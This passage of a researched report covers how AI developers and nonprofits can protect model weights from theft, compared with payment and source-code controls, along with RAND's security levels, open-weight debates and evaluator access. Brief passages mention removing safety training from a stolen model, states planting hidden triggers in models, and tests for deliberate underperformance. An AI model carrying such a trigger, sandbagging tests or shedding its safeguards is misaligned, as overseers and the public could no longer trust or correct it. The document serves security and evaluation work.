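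The developer also has to move the weights themselves when it opens a new data centre. It can't wait three months each time, so it needs a faster route for authorised transfers. That route is the best target for a thief. Requiring two-person approval there is sensible because the approver can see which file is going where, and the transfers are rare enough for someone to check each one.

### Hardware that releases weights only to approved machines

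An egress limit stops being useful once a developer has handed its weights to a customer or an external evaluator. A contract can restrict what the recipient does with them, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attempt by the company OPAQUE to provide one, called the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield a running program from whoever operates the machine.

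The developer encrypts the weights before sending them and sets conditions for their use. When the recipient starts the model, its machine requests the decryption key from a separate service, the key broker. The broker replies with a one-time challenge. The recipient's processor then produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that includes the challenge and a fingerprint of the running software. The graphics chip may have to produce one too. The broker checks the signatures, confirms that the statement is fresh and compares the details with the developer's conditions. If every check passes, it sends the key in a form that only that running program can open. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

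This is a promising design for an evaluator that needs to hold someone else's weights, but it is still immature. OPAQUE released it in September 2026 as a developer preview. The company says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. Pogorelec points out that the public demonstration is much more limited. It runs the broker and the model's side together in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but not the cryptographic verification of graphics chips.

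Physical attacks are a more serious problem. A thief who extracts the signing key from a chip can sign false attestations that the broker cannot distinguish from real ones. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys using equipment costing less than $1,000. The recipient of the weights usually has that access, or rents from a company that does. A flaw in the approved software could also let the weights out. A nonprofit could reasonably experiment with this hardware, but should not accept weights that it would be unable to protect without it.

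### Secrecy rules and payment rules

Computer scientists worked out rules for secrecy before they wrote down the rules for payments. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a US research organisation, produced a mathematical model of military secrecy for the Air Force. It gives every user a clearance and every file a classification, and its two main rules compare them:

- A user may read a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification.
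- A user may write to a file only if the file's classification is at least as high as the user's clearance.

The first rule is what most people would expect. The second prevents secrets from leaking to a lower level, and it applies to programs as well as people. Suppose the nonprofit has two levels, public and restricted, and its unreleased weights are restricted. An engineer with restricted clearance runs a free tool from the internet that secretly copies any large file it finds. The tool can read the weights because it runs with her clearance, but the second rule stops it from writing them to a public folder.

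The Bell-LaPadula model protects confidentiality and largely ignores integrity. Its second rule allows somebody with only public clearance to write to a restricted file, even one they cannot read, so they could ruin the weights without breaking either rule. Clark and Wilson's payment rules protect integrity but not confidentiality. A bookkeeper who copies the whole ledger to a memory stick changes nothing in it, so the accounts still balance. An organisation with valuable weights needs both kinds of rule, to stop the weights from being taken and to ensure that the model it runs is the one it trained.

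Strict secrecy rules would also make it impossible to offer a model to the public. The program that serves the model has to read the restricted weights and then send answers to customers who have no clearance. Bell and LaPadula allowed for "trusted" programs that are exempt from the second rule, and a serving program has to be one of these. Much of the security of the weights then depends on what this program can send out. If it sends only answers, customers can still use them for distillation, but they cannot download the weights.

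### The three assets side by side

The table compares the three assets at an organisation such as the 12-person nonprofit, with notes where a large laboratory differs.

| Question | Money | Source code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner still have it after a theft? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How does anyone notice? | The bank statement does not match the ledger | Access logs, if somebody reads them, or a copy that turns up elsewhere | Unusual data transfers, access logs, or a copy that turns up elsewhere |
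| Can the owner reverse it? | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | A bad change, usually yes; a theft, no | Tampering, yes, if a clean copy exists; a theft, no |
| How often do people use it legitimately? | A few payments a week | All day, by every engineer | Running the model may be constant; copying the file is rare |
| Who audits it? | An outside accountant, often every year | Usually nobody outside; users can check provenance if it exists | Usually nobody outside; large laboratories may hire security assessors |
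| Who bears the loss? | The organisation and its donors | The organisation; also its users, if a thief alters the code | The owner; also the public, if the model is dangerous |

Of the three, only stolen money leaves a gap in the owner's records. Reconciliation detects theft by finding that gap, and there is no equivalent check for weights. The best substitute is a complete log of who read the file. Someone has to review that log while the theft is still in progress, because discovering it afterwards does not recover the copy. Payment fraud is often irreversible too, but a bank can at least freeze an account.

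Much of the difference in approval rules comes from how often each action happens. The nonprofit's treasurer can spend five minutes on each of 15 payments a month. If the nonprofit's engineers opened code files 500 times a day and needed a colleague's approval each time, approvals would take up all their working time. Engineers change code far less often than they read it, so an organisation can require approval for changes. For weights, an organisation can let people run the model freely and require approval only for copying the file, which may happen a few times a month. To enforce this, the organisation has to prevent engineers from reading the file directly, because anyone who can read it can copy it without asking.

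The last row of the table matters most for organisations that hold other people's models. An evaluator that loses a developer's weights bears little of the loss itself, so it has less reason to improve its controls than a nonprofit that loses its own money. Developers therefore have good reason to set security conditions before they share weights.

### Why a clean financial audit says little about weights

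A clean audit is almost no evidence that a nonprofit looks after its model weights, even though donors often treat one as a sign that it looks after its assets. The main reason is that a model the organisation has trained itself usually does not appear in its accounts as an asset.

US accounting rules generally require an organisation to treat research and development costs as expenses when it incurs them (Topic 730 of the Financial Accounting Standards Board's rulebook). Separate rules for software allow or require an organisation to record some development costs as an asset once the project is far enough along. The rules have no category for trained models, so accountants have to decide which rules fit. In 2025, the board revised the rules for software that an organisation develops for its own use. Under the revision, an organisation cannot start recording an asset while significant uncertainty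 remains about whether novel or unproven features will work. Much of the work on a new AI model would therefore probably count as an expense.

Suppose the nonprofit spends $250,000 on cloud computing and $150,000 on salaries to train a model. Its accounts show $400,000 of expenses for the year but usually don't list the model as an asset. They do list the $80,000 server as equipment, because the nonprofit can use it for other projects, and an auditor may ask to see it. If a thief takes the server, the accounts are wrong until someone writes it off, but a thief can copy the weights without making any figure in the accounts incorrect.

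Recording the model as an asset would be of limited help. The balance sheet would show part of what the model cost, which may be far from what it is worth to the owner or to a thief. The nonprofit would still have a working model after a theft, so the recorded figure would fall only if the nonprofit concluded that the theft had reduced what it could expect to get from the model.

Managers of publicly traded companies must also report on internal control over financial reporting, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines in Rule 13a-15(f). Under this definition, a company needs accurate records of its transactions, proper authorisation of its receipts and spending, and reasonable assurance that it will prevent or promptly detect "unauthorized acquisition, use or disposition" of its assets.

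That last phrase would cover the theft of weights if the definition did not limit it to cases that could have a material effect on the financial statements. Weights that the company has already expensed have little or no recorded value to lose. A theft could still reduce later sales, and a lawyer might argue that this is material. In practice, the managers and auditors who test these controls concentrate on systems that feed the accounts. They check who can change the ledger software, for example, and may never look at the storage that holds the models.

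Anthropic will probably become an important test of how this works at a frontier developer. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Newly listed companies normally do not have to report on these controls until their second annual report, so any such report from Anthropic is some way off. A separate SEC rule, adopted in 2023, gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it was material, but a company can disclose only a theft that it has noticed.

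The SEC's rules for listed companies do not apply to an ordinary nonprofit. The federal grant rules are broader in one respect, because section 200.302 of the Uniform Guidance requires recipients to safeguard all assets they are accountable for under an award. An auditor who starts from the ledger and the equipment list is still unlikely to ask about a model that appears in neither.

A theft might appear in the financial records as a small charge for data transfer, since cloud companies often charge for outgoing data. At nine cents a gigabyte, a common list price, the one-terabyte model would add about $90 to the bill and the 14-gigabyte model would add $1.26, and an auditor would have no reason to investigate either amount.

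Donors who want assurance about weights need a different kind of examination, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 examination, in which an independent accountant tests an organisation's security controls over several months. Anthropic says it has tried to align its weight security broadly with the SOC 2 framework and two international standards, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which is a weaker claim than having passed an examination. An organisation being examined also helps decide which systems the accountant tests, so a donor should check that they include the storage that holds the weights.

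## The case for guarding model weights more strictly than money

Some security researchers argue that if a developer protects the weights of the most capable AI models in proportion to what it could lose, it will protect them too little. The same rule usually gives an organisation roughly the right controls for its bank account.

A fairly small group of people makes this argument. Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 study of weight security. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote it, is the chief executive of Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI developers. Lisa Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project drafting a standard for protecting weights against the most capable states. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI. They mostly compare weights with an AI developer's other assets and rarely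 mention money, but their reasoning also shows why payment controls are a poor guide to protecting weights.

### Why owners may protect weights too little

The first argument is that much of a developer's investment ends up in the weights. RAND quotes an estimate that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train, meaning a single AI chip would have needed thousands of years. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without having to train it.

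RAND also concentrated on weights because they are easier to protect than a developer's other assets. Many employees need to know a model's design, and they can remember it when they leave. The weights are terabytes of numbers, too many to memorise, and most people who use them never need to read the file. Money spent on protecting the weights should therefore achieve more than the same amount spent on keeping the design secret.

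Once a copy of a model's weights leaks, the owner cannot get it back. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked by 2024. It cites leaks of language models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both developers had given the weights to outsiders, and in each case a recipient apparently passed them on without a break-in.

A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish described how his group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model, for a few hundred dollars. He added that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be careful with it. Some plans for using a model that may not be trustworthy depend on the developer watching it closely and holding back when something looks wrong, which a thief racing to catch up may not do.

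Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people other than its owner. If criminals used the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most, while the developer would lose some sales and reputation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives an example of tampering rather than theft. A foreign state could plant a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, which would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime.

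A short calculation shows how this affects spending on security. Suppose a security measure costs C a year and lowers the yearly probability of theft by p. A theft would cost the owner L and everyone else H. The owner gains from the measure if:

C < p × L

Society as a whole gains from it if:

C < p × (L + H)

Suppose a security measure costs $2 million a year and lowers the annual probability of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the owner $100 million, the measure saves the owner an average of $1 million a year, so the owner will not buy it. If the theft would also do $900 million of harm to other people, the measure saves an average of $10 million a year in total and is well worth its cost.

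For money, H is usually small. If somebody steals $80,000 from the 12-person nonprofit, the nonprofit and its donors bear the loss, and few other people are worse off. The nonprofit therefore has about the right incentive to protect its bank account, even if it sometimes neglects to do so.

Competition also discourages companies from spending enough to protect weights. Nevo points out that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals don't. Ladish guessed that protection against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, although he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. He thought ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to keep out criminal gangs and, for some companies, many state attackers, but not a leading state that badly wants a particular model.

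### How RAND built its security levels

Most people who discuss weight security now use the vocabulary of RAND's study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study was intended to help AI companies and governments discuss how secure a model is without the companies revealing their defences. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six worked on information security for governments. It also uses academic papers, security companies' reports, official documents and news stories.

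From these sources the researchers compiled 38 types of attack, which they call attack vectors. They included an attack if they found evidence that someone had carried it out in the real world. They also included it if several experts said that it had happened but that the evidence was secret, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. The list has nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
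- compromising existing login credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- difficult forms of access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery

The researchers then defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Experts scored each attack for each class from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each score was an estimate of how likely one operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needed other attacks to steal them.

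*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists all the scores. Attacks on login credentials scored 2 or 3 for amateurs and 3 to 5 for criminal syndicates. Most physical attacks scored 1 for amateurs, but all except a military takeover scored at least 3 for the most capable states.

Each security level is the protection needed against one class of attacker. If an attack scored above 1 for a class, the controls against it belong at that class's level or below. The researchers adjusted the results after further discussions with experts, so the scores alone do not determine the levels.

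| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise; several days; up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers; hardware security keys for sensitive operations; compulsory outside reviews |
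| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million. An insider has less money and skill but more access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive access; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists; a year; up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware that caps outgoing data; confidential computing; vetting of investors |
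| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; several years; up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; supervised access for everyone; extremely reliable suppliers only |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a well-equipped attacker will probably get through some of them. A single gap can still make the other protections useless. If the 12-person nonprofit secured its servers but let an engineer keep a copy of the model on a laptop, it would fail SL2, and a thief would target the laptop.

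Payment controls are designed from the start to guard against dishonest employees, and even a small charity may ask for two signatures on a large payment. But RAND's scale does not cover insiders until SL3, which is also the first level to include approval by several people. An organisation at SL2 could be well protected against strangers and still let the engineer who trained a model leave with a copy. RAND itself calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

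In 2024, Nevo and colleagues listed urgent measures for protecting model weights, and thought a frontier developer could complete most of them within about a year. The measures included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and paying outside experts to attempt a realistic theft. They found that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented these measures.

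### What others have built on the levels

RAND described SL5 only in outline and said that nobody could achieve it yet. The SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the standard, appeared in March 2026. It covers measures such as secure buildings and chips with the right security features, because these take years to prepare.

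The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the most valuable weights sit in "weight enclaves", which run only software that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively there. To move out more data than an enclave's outgoing limit allows, the developer has to carry it on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this rule might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

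Jobs are graded as well as machines. Each job has one of five Sensitivity Levels, based on how much access it gives to the protected models and the systems around them. Staff at the lowest level sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and go through background checks every 18 months. From the third level they must also report foreign contacts, and from the fourth they must give notice of travel. At the fifth they accept restrictions that continue after they leave, and the checks take place every 13 months. Any operation on the weights needs two people, at least one of whom must hold the highest level. This is closer to requiring the treasurer's approval for a large payment than to accepting approval from any available colleague.

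A contributor to the scheme, posting on a forum as luiscosio, described it as a way of labelling assets. A developer would label its weights, training data, test sets and other assets by sensitivity, and each label would determine who may use the asset, where it may run and whether two people must be present. The two accounts are compatible, since a developer must know which assets are sensitive before it can grade the jobs that involve them. A small nonprofit could apply the basic idea with a one-page list.

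The task force has moved on to building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to a profile of Thiergart by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The work may still be too slow. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosted the project, predicts that on the default path AI systems will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

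Other researchers have extended RAND's levels to different assets and threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five corresponding levels for AI know-how. They suggest that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. RAND's original levels cover only theft and copying, so a developer could meet one and still run a model that somebody had altered. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST write voluntary standards against tampering, with levels designed for the attackers described in SL4 and SL5.

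The broadest follow-up is *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda for the whole field. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth, partnerships between government and industry sixth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

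The six projects ranked most cost-effective were cheaper and more general than confidential computing and the hardware module, neither of which made the list. They included a shared library of security tools and guidance, standards for simulated attacks, and plans for responding to incidents. The experts seem to have thought that hardware protection for weights matters a great deal but that other work gives better value for money. That is useful for organisations with small budgets, although the agenda is not specifically about them.

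### What developers have promised

Many frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. RAND found in 2024 that these frameworks did not yet contain concrete security plans, and hoped its security levels would help fill the gap.

Nevo was disappointed by the frameworks in force in 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. By RAND's definition, SL2 would keep out opportunistic professionals but not criminal syndicates or insiders. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these frameworks often, so his criticisms may not apply to the current ones.

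Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the source of the ten controls described earlier, does not match any RAND level exactly. It is meant to provide most of SL3's protection against outsiders but much less of its protection against staff, because "sophisticated insiders" are outside its scope. RAND's example of an SL3 insider, a senior member of the research team, would probably count as sophisticated.

Promises are also a poor guide to actual security. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. A year later, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were well below the rest. Both have inside knowledge of the industry, but neither based the estimate on published audits, and developers have little reason to announce that their security is weak.

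### Objections and replies

The levels rest largely on expert judgement. Most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers, so each score is a rough summary, not a true average. The study also gives inconsistent counts of the attacks that only a state could carry out, with eight in the main text, about a dozen in the summary and at least nine in the printed scores. Nobody has published a comparison of theft rates at organisations with different security levels, which would test the scale most directly.

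The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only modestly about SL3. They disagreed more about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to its weights to a few dozen or fewer, and about egress limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

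RAND replies that relying only on known attacks would be worse. States usually keep their best methods secret, and many of their operations go undiscovered for years, so the public record understates what they can do. The researchers also rejected experts' claims when known cases contradicted them, and they present the levels as a rough tool, not a standard. RAND's argument is a good reason to take state attackers seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe that a particular set of controls would stop them, because researchers cannot learn from secret attacks which defences work.

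The RAND study, the SL5 draft and the 2026 agenda also share contributors. Phil Venables, formerly head of security at Google Cloud, contributed to all three, and several other people worked on two. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had written them. Some contributors also stand to profit. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells security assessments and could gain business from the agenda's recommendations, one of which is a standard for simulated attacks. They gave the disclosure to their peer reviewers and asked them to look for bias. This is better practice than in most industry reports, but the recommendations that match Irregular's services still deserve somewhat less weight.

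The upper levels also depend on help that a developer cannot buy. RAND expects SL5 to need assistance from national security agencies, and Thiergart says it will need industry and government to work together. Nevo thinks governments would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on specially secured data centres. Background checks are a particular problem because private employers cannot see everything that a government can when it vets staff. Whether private checks could ever be good enough is an open question, according to Thiergart and colleagues. But Thiergart considers government clearances too slow for the AI industry, and many of the engineers American developers rely on are not US citizens.

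Supporters reply that governments and developers can develop the hardware, buildings and vetting for SL5 now without committing to use them, then apply them later if a model turns out to need them. Thiergart also argues that partial measures at least make theft more expensive, which may be enough to deter some attackers. This seems right for SL3 and much of SL4, where each control can stop some attackers even if the most capable states get through. It is less convincing for the most expensive parts of SL5, which are hard to justify if a top state would succeed anyway.

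Finally, the argument is strongest for models that could do grave harm and weakens quickly for others. Suppose the 12-person nonprofit trains a model with 7 billion weights that is no more capable than several that anyone can download for free. The nonprofit still could not recall a stolen copy, but the thief would have saved little by taking it. Removing the model's safeguards would add little danger, since people can already do the same to the free models. H in the earlier calculation would be close to zero, so the nonprofit could reasonably decide how to protect the model by considering its own losses.

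RAND and the SL5 Task Force largely accept this. RAND excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, and says the right level of security depends partly on whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. The draft SL5 standard protects only models that pass a capability threshold set by each developer. Ladish said in early 2024 that the models of the time were not dangerous enough for a theft to be catastrophic, though models have become far more capable since then.

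A developer may not know how dangerous a new model is until it has tested it, so RAND suggests that developers might protect potentially risky models by default until they have assessed them. This is sensible for a frontier developer, since a leak during testing would be permanent and a few weeks of extra security are a small burden by comparison. A nonprofit that trains small models with familiar methods and public data has much less reason for caution, unless it works on something unusually hazardous, such as a model trained to design viruses.

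## The case against strict controls on weights

Some critics of strict weight security think it harms science, because outside researchers cannot check or improve a model they cannot inspect. Others think it achieves little, because outsiders can also reproduce a model's abilities using its answers, knowledge from staff who change jobs, or published ideas. These objections are independent, so a good reply to one does not answer the other.

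### What open weights allow

Publishing weights is the main purpose of some nonprofits. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), a US research institute, releases its Olmo models along with their training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers need all of these to reproduce results and test safety claims, and should not have to rely on a developer's assurances.

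Strict controls on finished models would defeat the purpose of an organisation like EleutherAI, which has 15 full- and part-time staff and is about the size of the 12-person nonprofit. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group that wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, and one of its aims now is to ensure that the ability to study large models "is not restricted to a handful of companies". It publishes its Pythia models with their checkpoints and the order of their training data, so other people can study how a model learns.

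Most scientists can use closed models only through chat pages or programming interfaces, which usually return little more than text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains what these scientists lose as a result.

Scientists who can use a model only through its developer's service cannot be sure which version they tested, because developers update their products and withdraw old versions. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the measurement on them. A scientist who has downloaded a model's weights can keep the file and run the same version years later.

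Researchers without access to the weights cannot tell which part of a closed product produced an answer. The product may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the language model. If it does well at arithmetic, that may be because of the calculator rather than the model.

Finally, a model's text output leaves out most of what the model computes. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A model that has learned how objects behave should assign "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the next word, even if it ranks "clothes" first. A researcher with the weights can read these probabilities directly. Without the weights, she can only ask the model for them, and its answers may be wrong.

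Researchers cannot answer every question about a model from its weights alone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which favours open release, concedes that nobody can reproduce a model's training without the data and the training code. This is why Ai2 publishes more than Meta does with Llama. According to Ai2, researchers used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that reworded copies of test questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Another group searched large text collections to study how the model reasons about drug names, and neither group could have done its work through a chat page.

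A closed model is good enough for some research, such as showing that a task is possible at all, finding a mathematical proof that other people can check, or studying how the public uses a popular product. Co-author Catherine Arnett works at EleutherAI and so has some interest in the conclusion, but a reader can check most of the reasoning without trusting her.

A company that controls a model decides who may use it, even in an emergency, so open models are also useful when a company refuses to help. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, its security team tried to use commercial models to analyse records of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained malicious commands. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes how the team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The problem is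 real, although OpenMined, a nonprofit, uses the story to promote its own data-sharing technology.

### Publication and theft

The best reply to the argument from research is that strict controls guard against theft but leave the owner free to publish. Ai2 can keep an unfinished Olmo model on a locked server and still publish it the following month. Poor security also would not give scientists the data and documentation they need.

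An owner who plans to publish a model's weights can also prepare the model for release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes careful selection of training data as one of the best current ways to make a model harder to misuse after release. A company that never planned to publish may have relied instead on filters around the model, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them.

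*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that developers release models in stages and experiment with partial access first. A nonprofit that does this has to keep the weights private between the first stage and the last, so publishing carefully requires some access control.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that open science justifies careless security, but a much weaker one to the complaint that companies keep too many models closed. The Singapore Consensus accepts that releasing some models could enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power. The developer usually decides which kind of model it has, and it may have commercial reasons to choose secrecy. It can also cite security as a respectable reason for turning researchers away.

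Releasing weights does not give everyone an equal chance to do research. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* points out that researchers also need computing power, mentorship and the chance to lead their own projects. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports an award of $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open AI infrastructure for science. Most nonprofits will never have that much money, so they depend on what the few with such funding choose to publish.

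### Other ways for capability to leave

However well a company secures its weights, it still has to sell answers to customers, and a rival can use those answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that distillation also has legitimate uses, such as making a cheaper version of a large model. A rival collecting answers may also be hard to tell from a busy customer.

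The company's engineers can also leave. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that job moves are a central way for unwritten know-how to pass between firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. An engineer who leaves without copying any files still remembers which approaches failed, and that knowledge could save her next employer months of work.

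Ideas are even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a valuable method is often simple enough to pass on in a conversation or pick up from a glimpse of a screen. An egress limit that would delay the theft of a terabyte for three months would not slow the leak of such a method.

Alec Muffett's *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless* takes this reasoning furthest, arguing that developers should give their work away and stay ahead by improving it faster than anyone else. Muffett, a security engineer, began working with large computers in 1985, when AT&T owned the Unix operating system. Universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T shared it under strict legal conditions, which people largely ignored. By about 1995, Linux had become a credible free replacement, and the value of AT&T's secrets collapsed. Muffett considers RAND's advice on weights sensible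 for a company's personnel database but useless for frontier models.

The Unix story is a good warning to a company that expects secrecy to protect its profits for ever, but it is less relevant to safety. AT&T had handed its code to many universities, whereas a developer can keep weights on a few servers. Programmers also replaced Unix by writing a new system, Linux, and by Muffett's dates the old one lasted about 20 years. Someone who worries that criminals will get hold of a dangerous model might be glad of even one year's delay.

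The general reply is that a leak by one route does not make another harmless. A charity does not give up two-person approval for payments because a criminal could still send it a false invoice. Stealing the weights also yields more than distilling the model. A thief gets the whole model and keeps it, while a rival who distils it gets only some of its abilities, has to pay for training, and can lose access if the developer closes its account.

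Other leaks do reduce the value of protecting weights, and the earlier calculation shows by how much. In that example, a security measure cost $2 million a year and prevented an average of $10 million a year in harm to the owner and everyone else. Let s be the share of that harm that would happen anyway through other routes. The measure is worth its cost if:

C < p × (L + H) × (1 − s)

The measure is worth buying only if less than 80% of the harm would happen anyway. It prevents $3 million of harm a year if that share is 70%, but only $1 million if it is 90%. The critics therefore have to show that the share is above 80%, which is harder than showing that other leaks exist.

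The share also depends on the thief. A large rival with its own chips and engineers might soon reproduce most of a model's abilities without the file, so s could be high. A criminal gang usually cannot train a frontier model or hire people who can, so stealing the weights may be its only practical way to run one without safeguards, unless a comparable open-weight model already exists.

Weak protection for weights would also make the other leaks worse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who has the weights can learn some of the methods that produced them. They recommend that an organisation secure its weights first and then add protections for its know-how.

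This reply is least convincing for organisations with small budgets. If the 12-person nonprofit publishes its methods and trains models much like those anyone can download, s is close to 1. Building a vault for the weights would take its engineers' time away from fixing exposed passwords, which threaten the bank account as well.

### What evaluators can see

It is hard to decide whether external evaluators should get a model's weights. The weights are the developer's most valuable file, so it has good reason not to give them to a small outside organisation. But the public has good reason to want more than the developer's word that the model is safe.

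*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible access arrangements into three kinds, each of which includes everything the previous one allows.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it helps to find | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Obvious dangerous abilities; simple ways round the safeguards | Answers that someone could use for distillation |
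| Grey-box | See the probabilities behind the answers and some internal values; train the model further on chosen examples | Rare behaviour; abilities that safety training conceals | Details of the model's design; ways to defeat its safeguards |
| White-box | Read and change all the internal values; train the model towards any goal | Hidden triggers; deliberate underperformance in tests | Possibly enough to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights |

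Black-box testing works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but a company with millions of customers would see it every day.

With grey-box access, the evaluator can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer from the probability of each word in it. This is much quicker than waiting for the model to produce the answer, although the model might express the same harmful idea in thousands of other ways. The evaluator can also train the model on a few harmful examples. If the model then gives competent instructions for making a weapon, it probably had most of the knowledge already and had only learned to refuse.

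The same probabilities reveal part of the model's design. A model might calculate scores for 100,000 possible next tokens from only a few thousand internal numbers. The scores can therefore vary in only a few thousand independent ways, and an outsider who collects enough of them can work out how many of these internal numbers there are. Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on commercial models in 2024.

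White-box access helps when a model behaves normally in tests but badly in response to a hidden trigger. The evaluator may never guess the trigger, but might find traces of it in the model's activations. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer could provide this access while keeping the weights on its own servers, with the evaluator working through a controlled connection or on site.

Most evaluators get much less than this. Outside evaluations typically rely on black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues found no public example of outside evaluators with white-box access to a closed model. They also report that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

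### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that companies and regulators could use to define it. They based the levels on public evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts.

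At Access Level 1, evaluators get black-box access and basic information, such as which dangerous topics the developer removed from the training data. They can also test a version of the model without safety training and switch its filters off. This level might suit a minor update. Access Level 2 adds grey-box tools and a detailed account of the developer's own tests, and might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at both levels, which is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU code.

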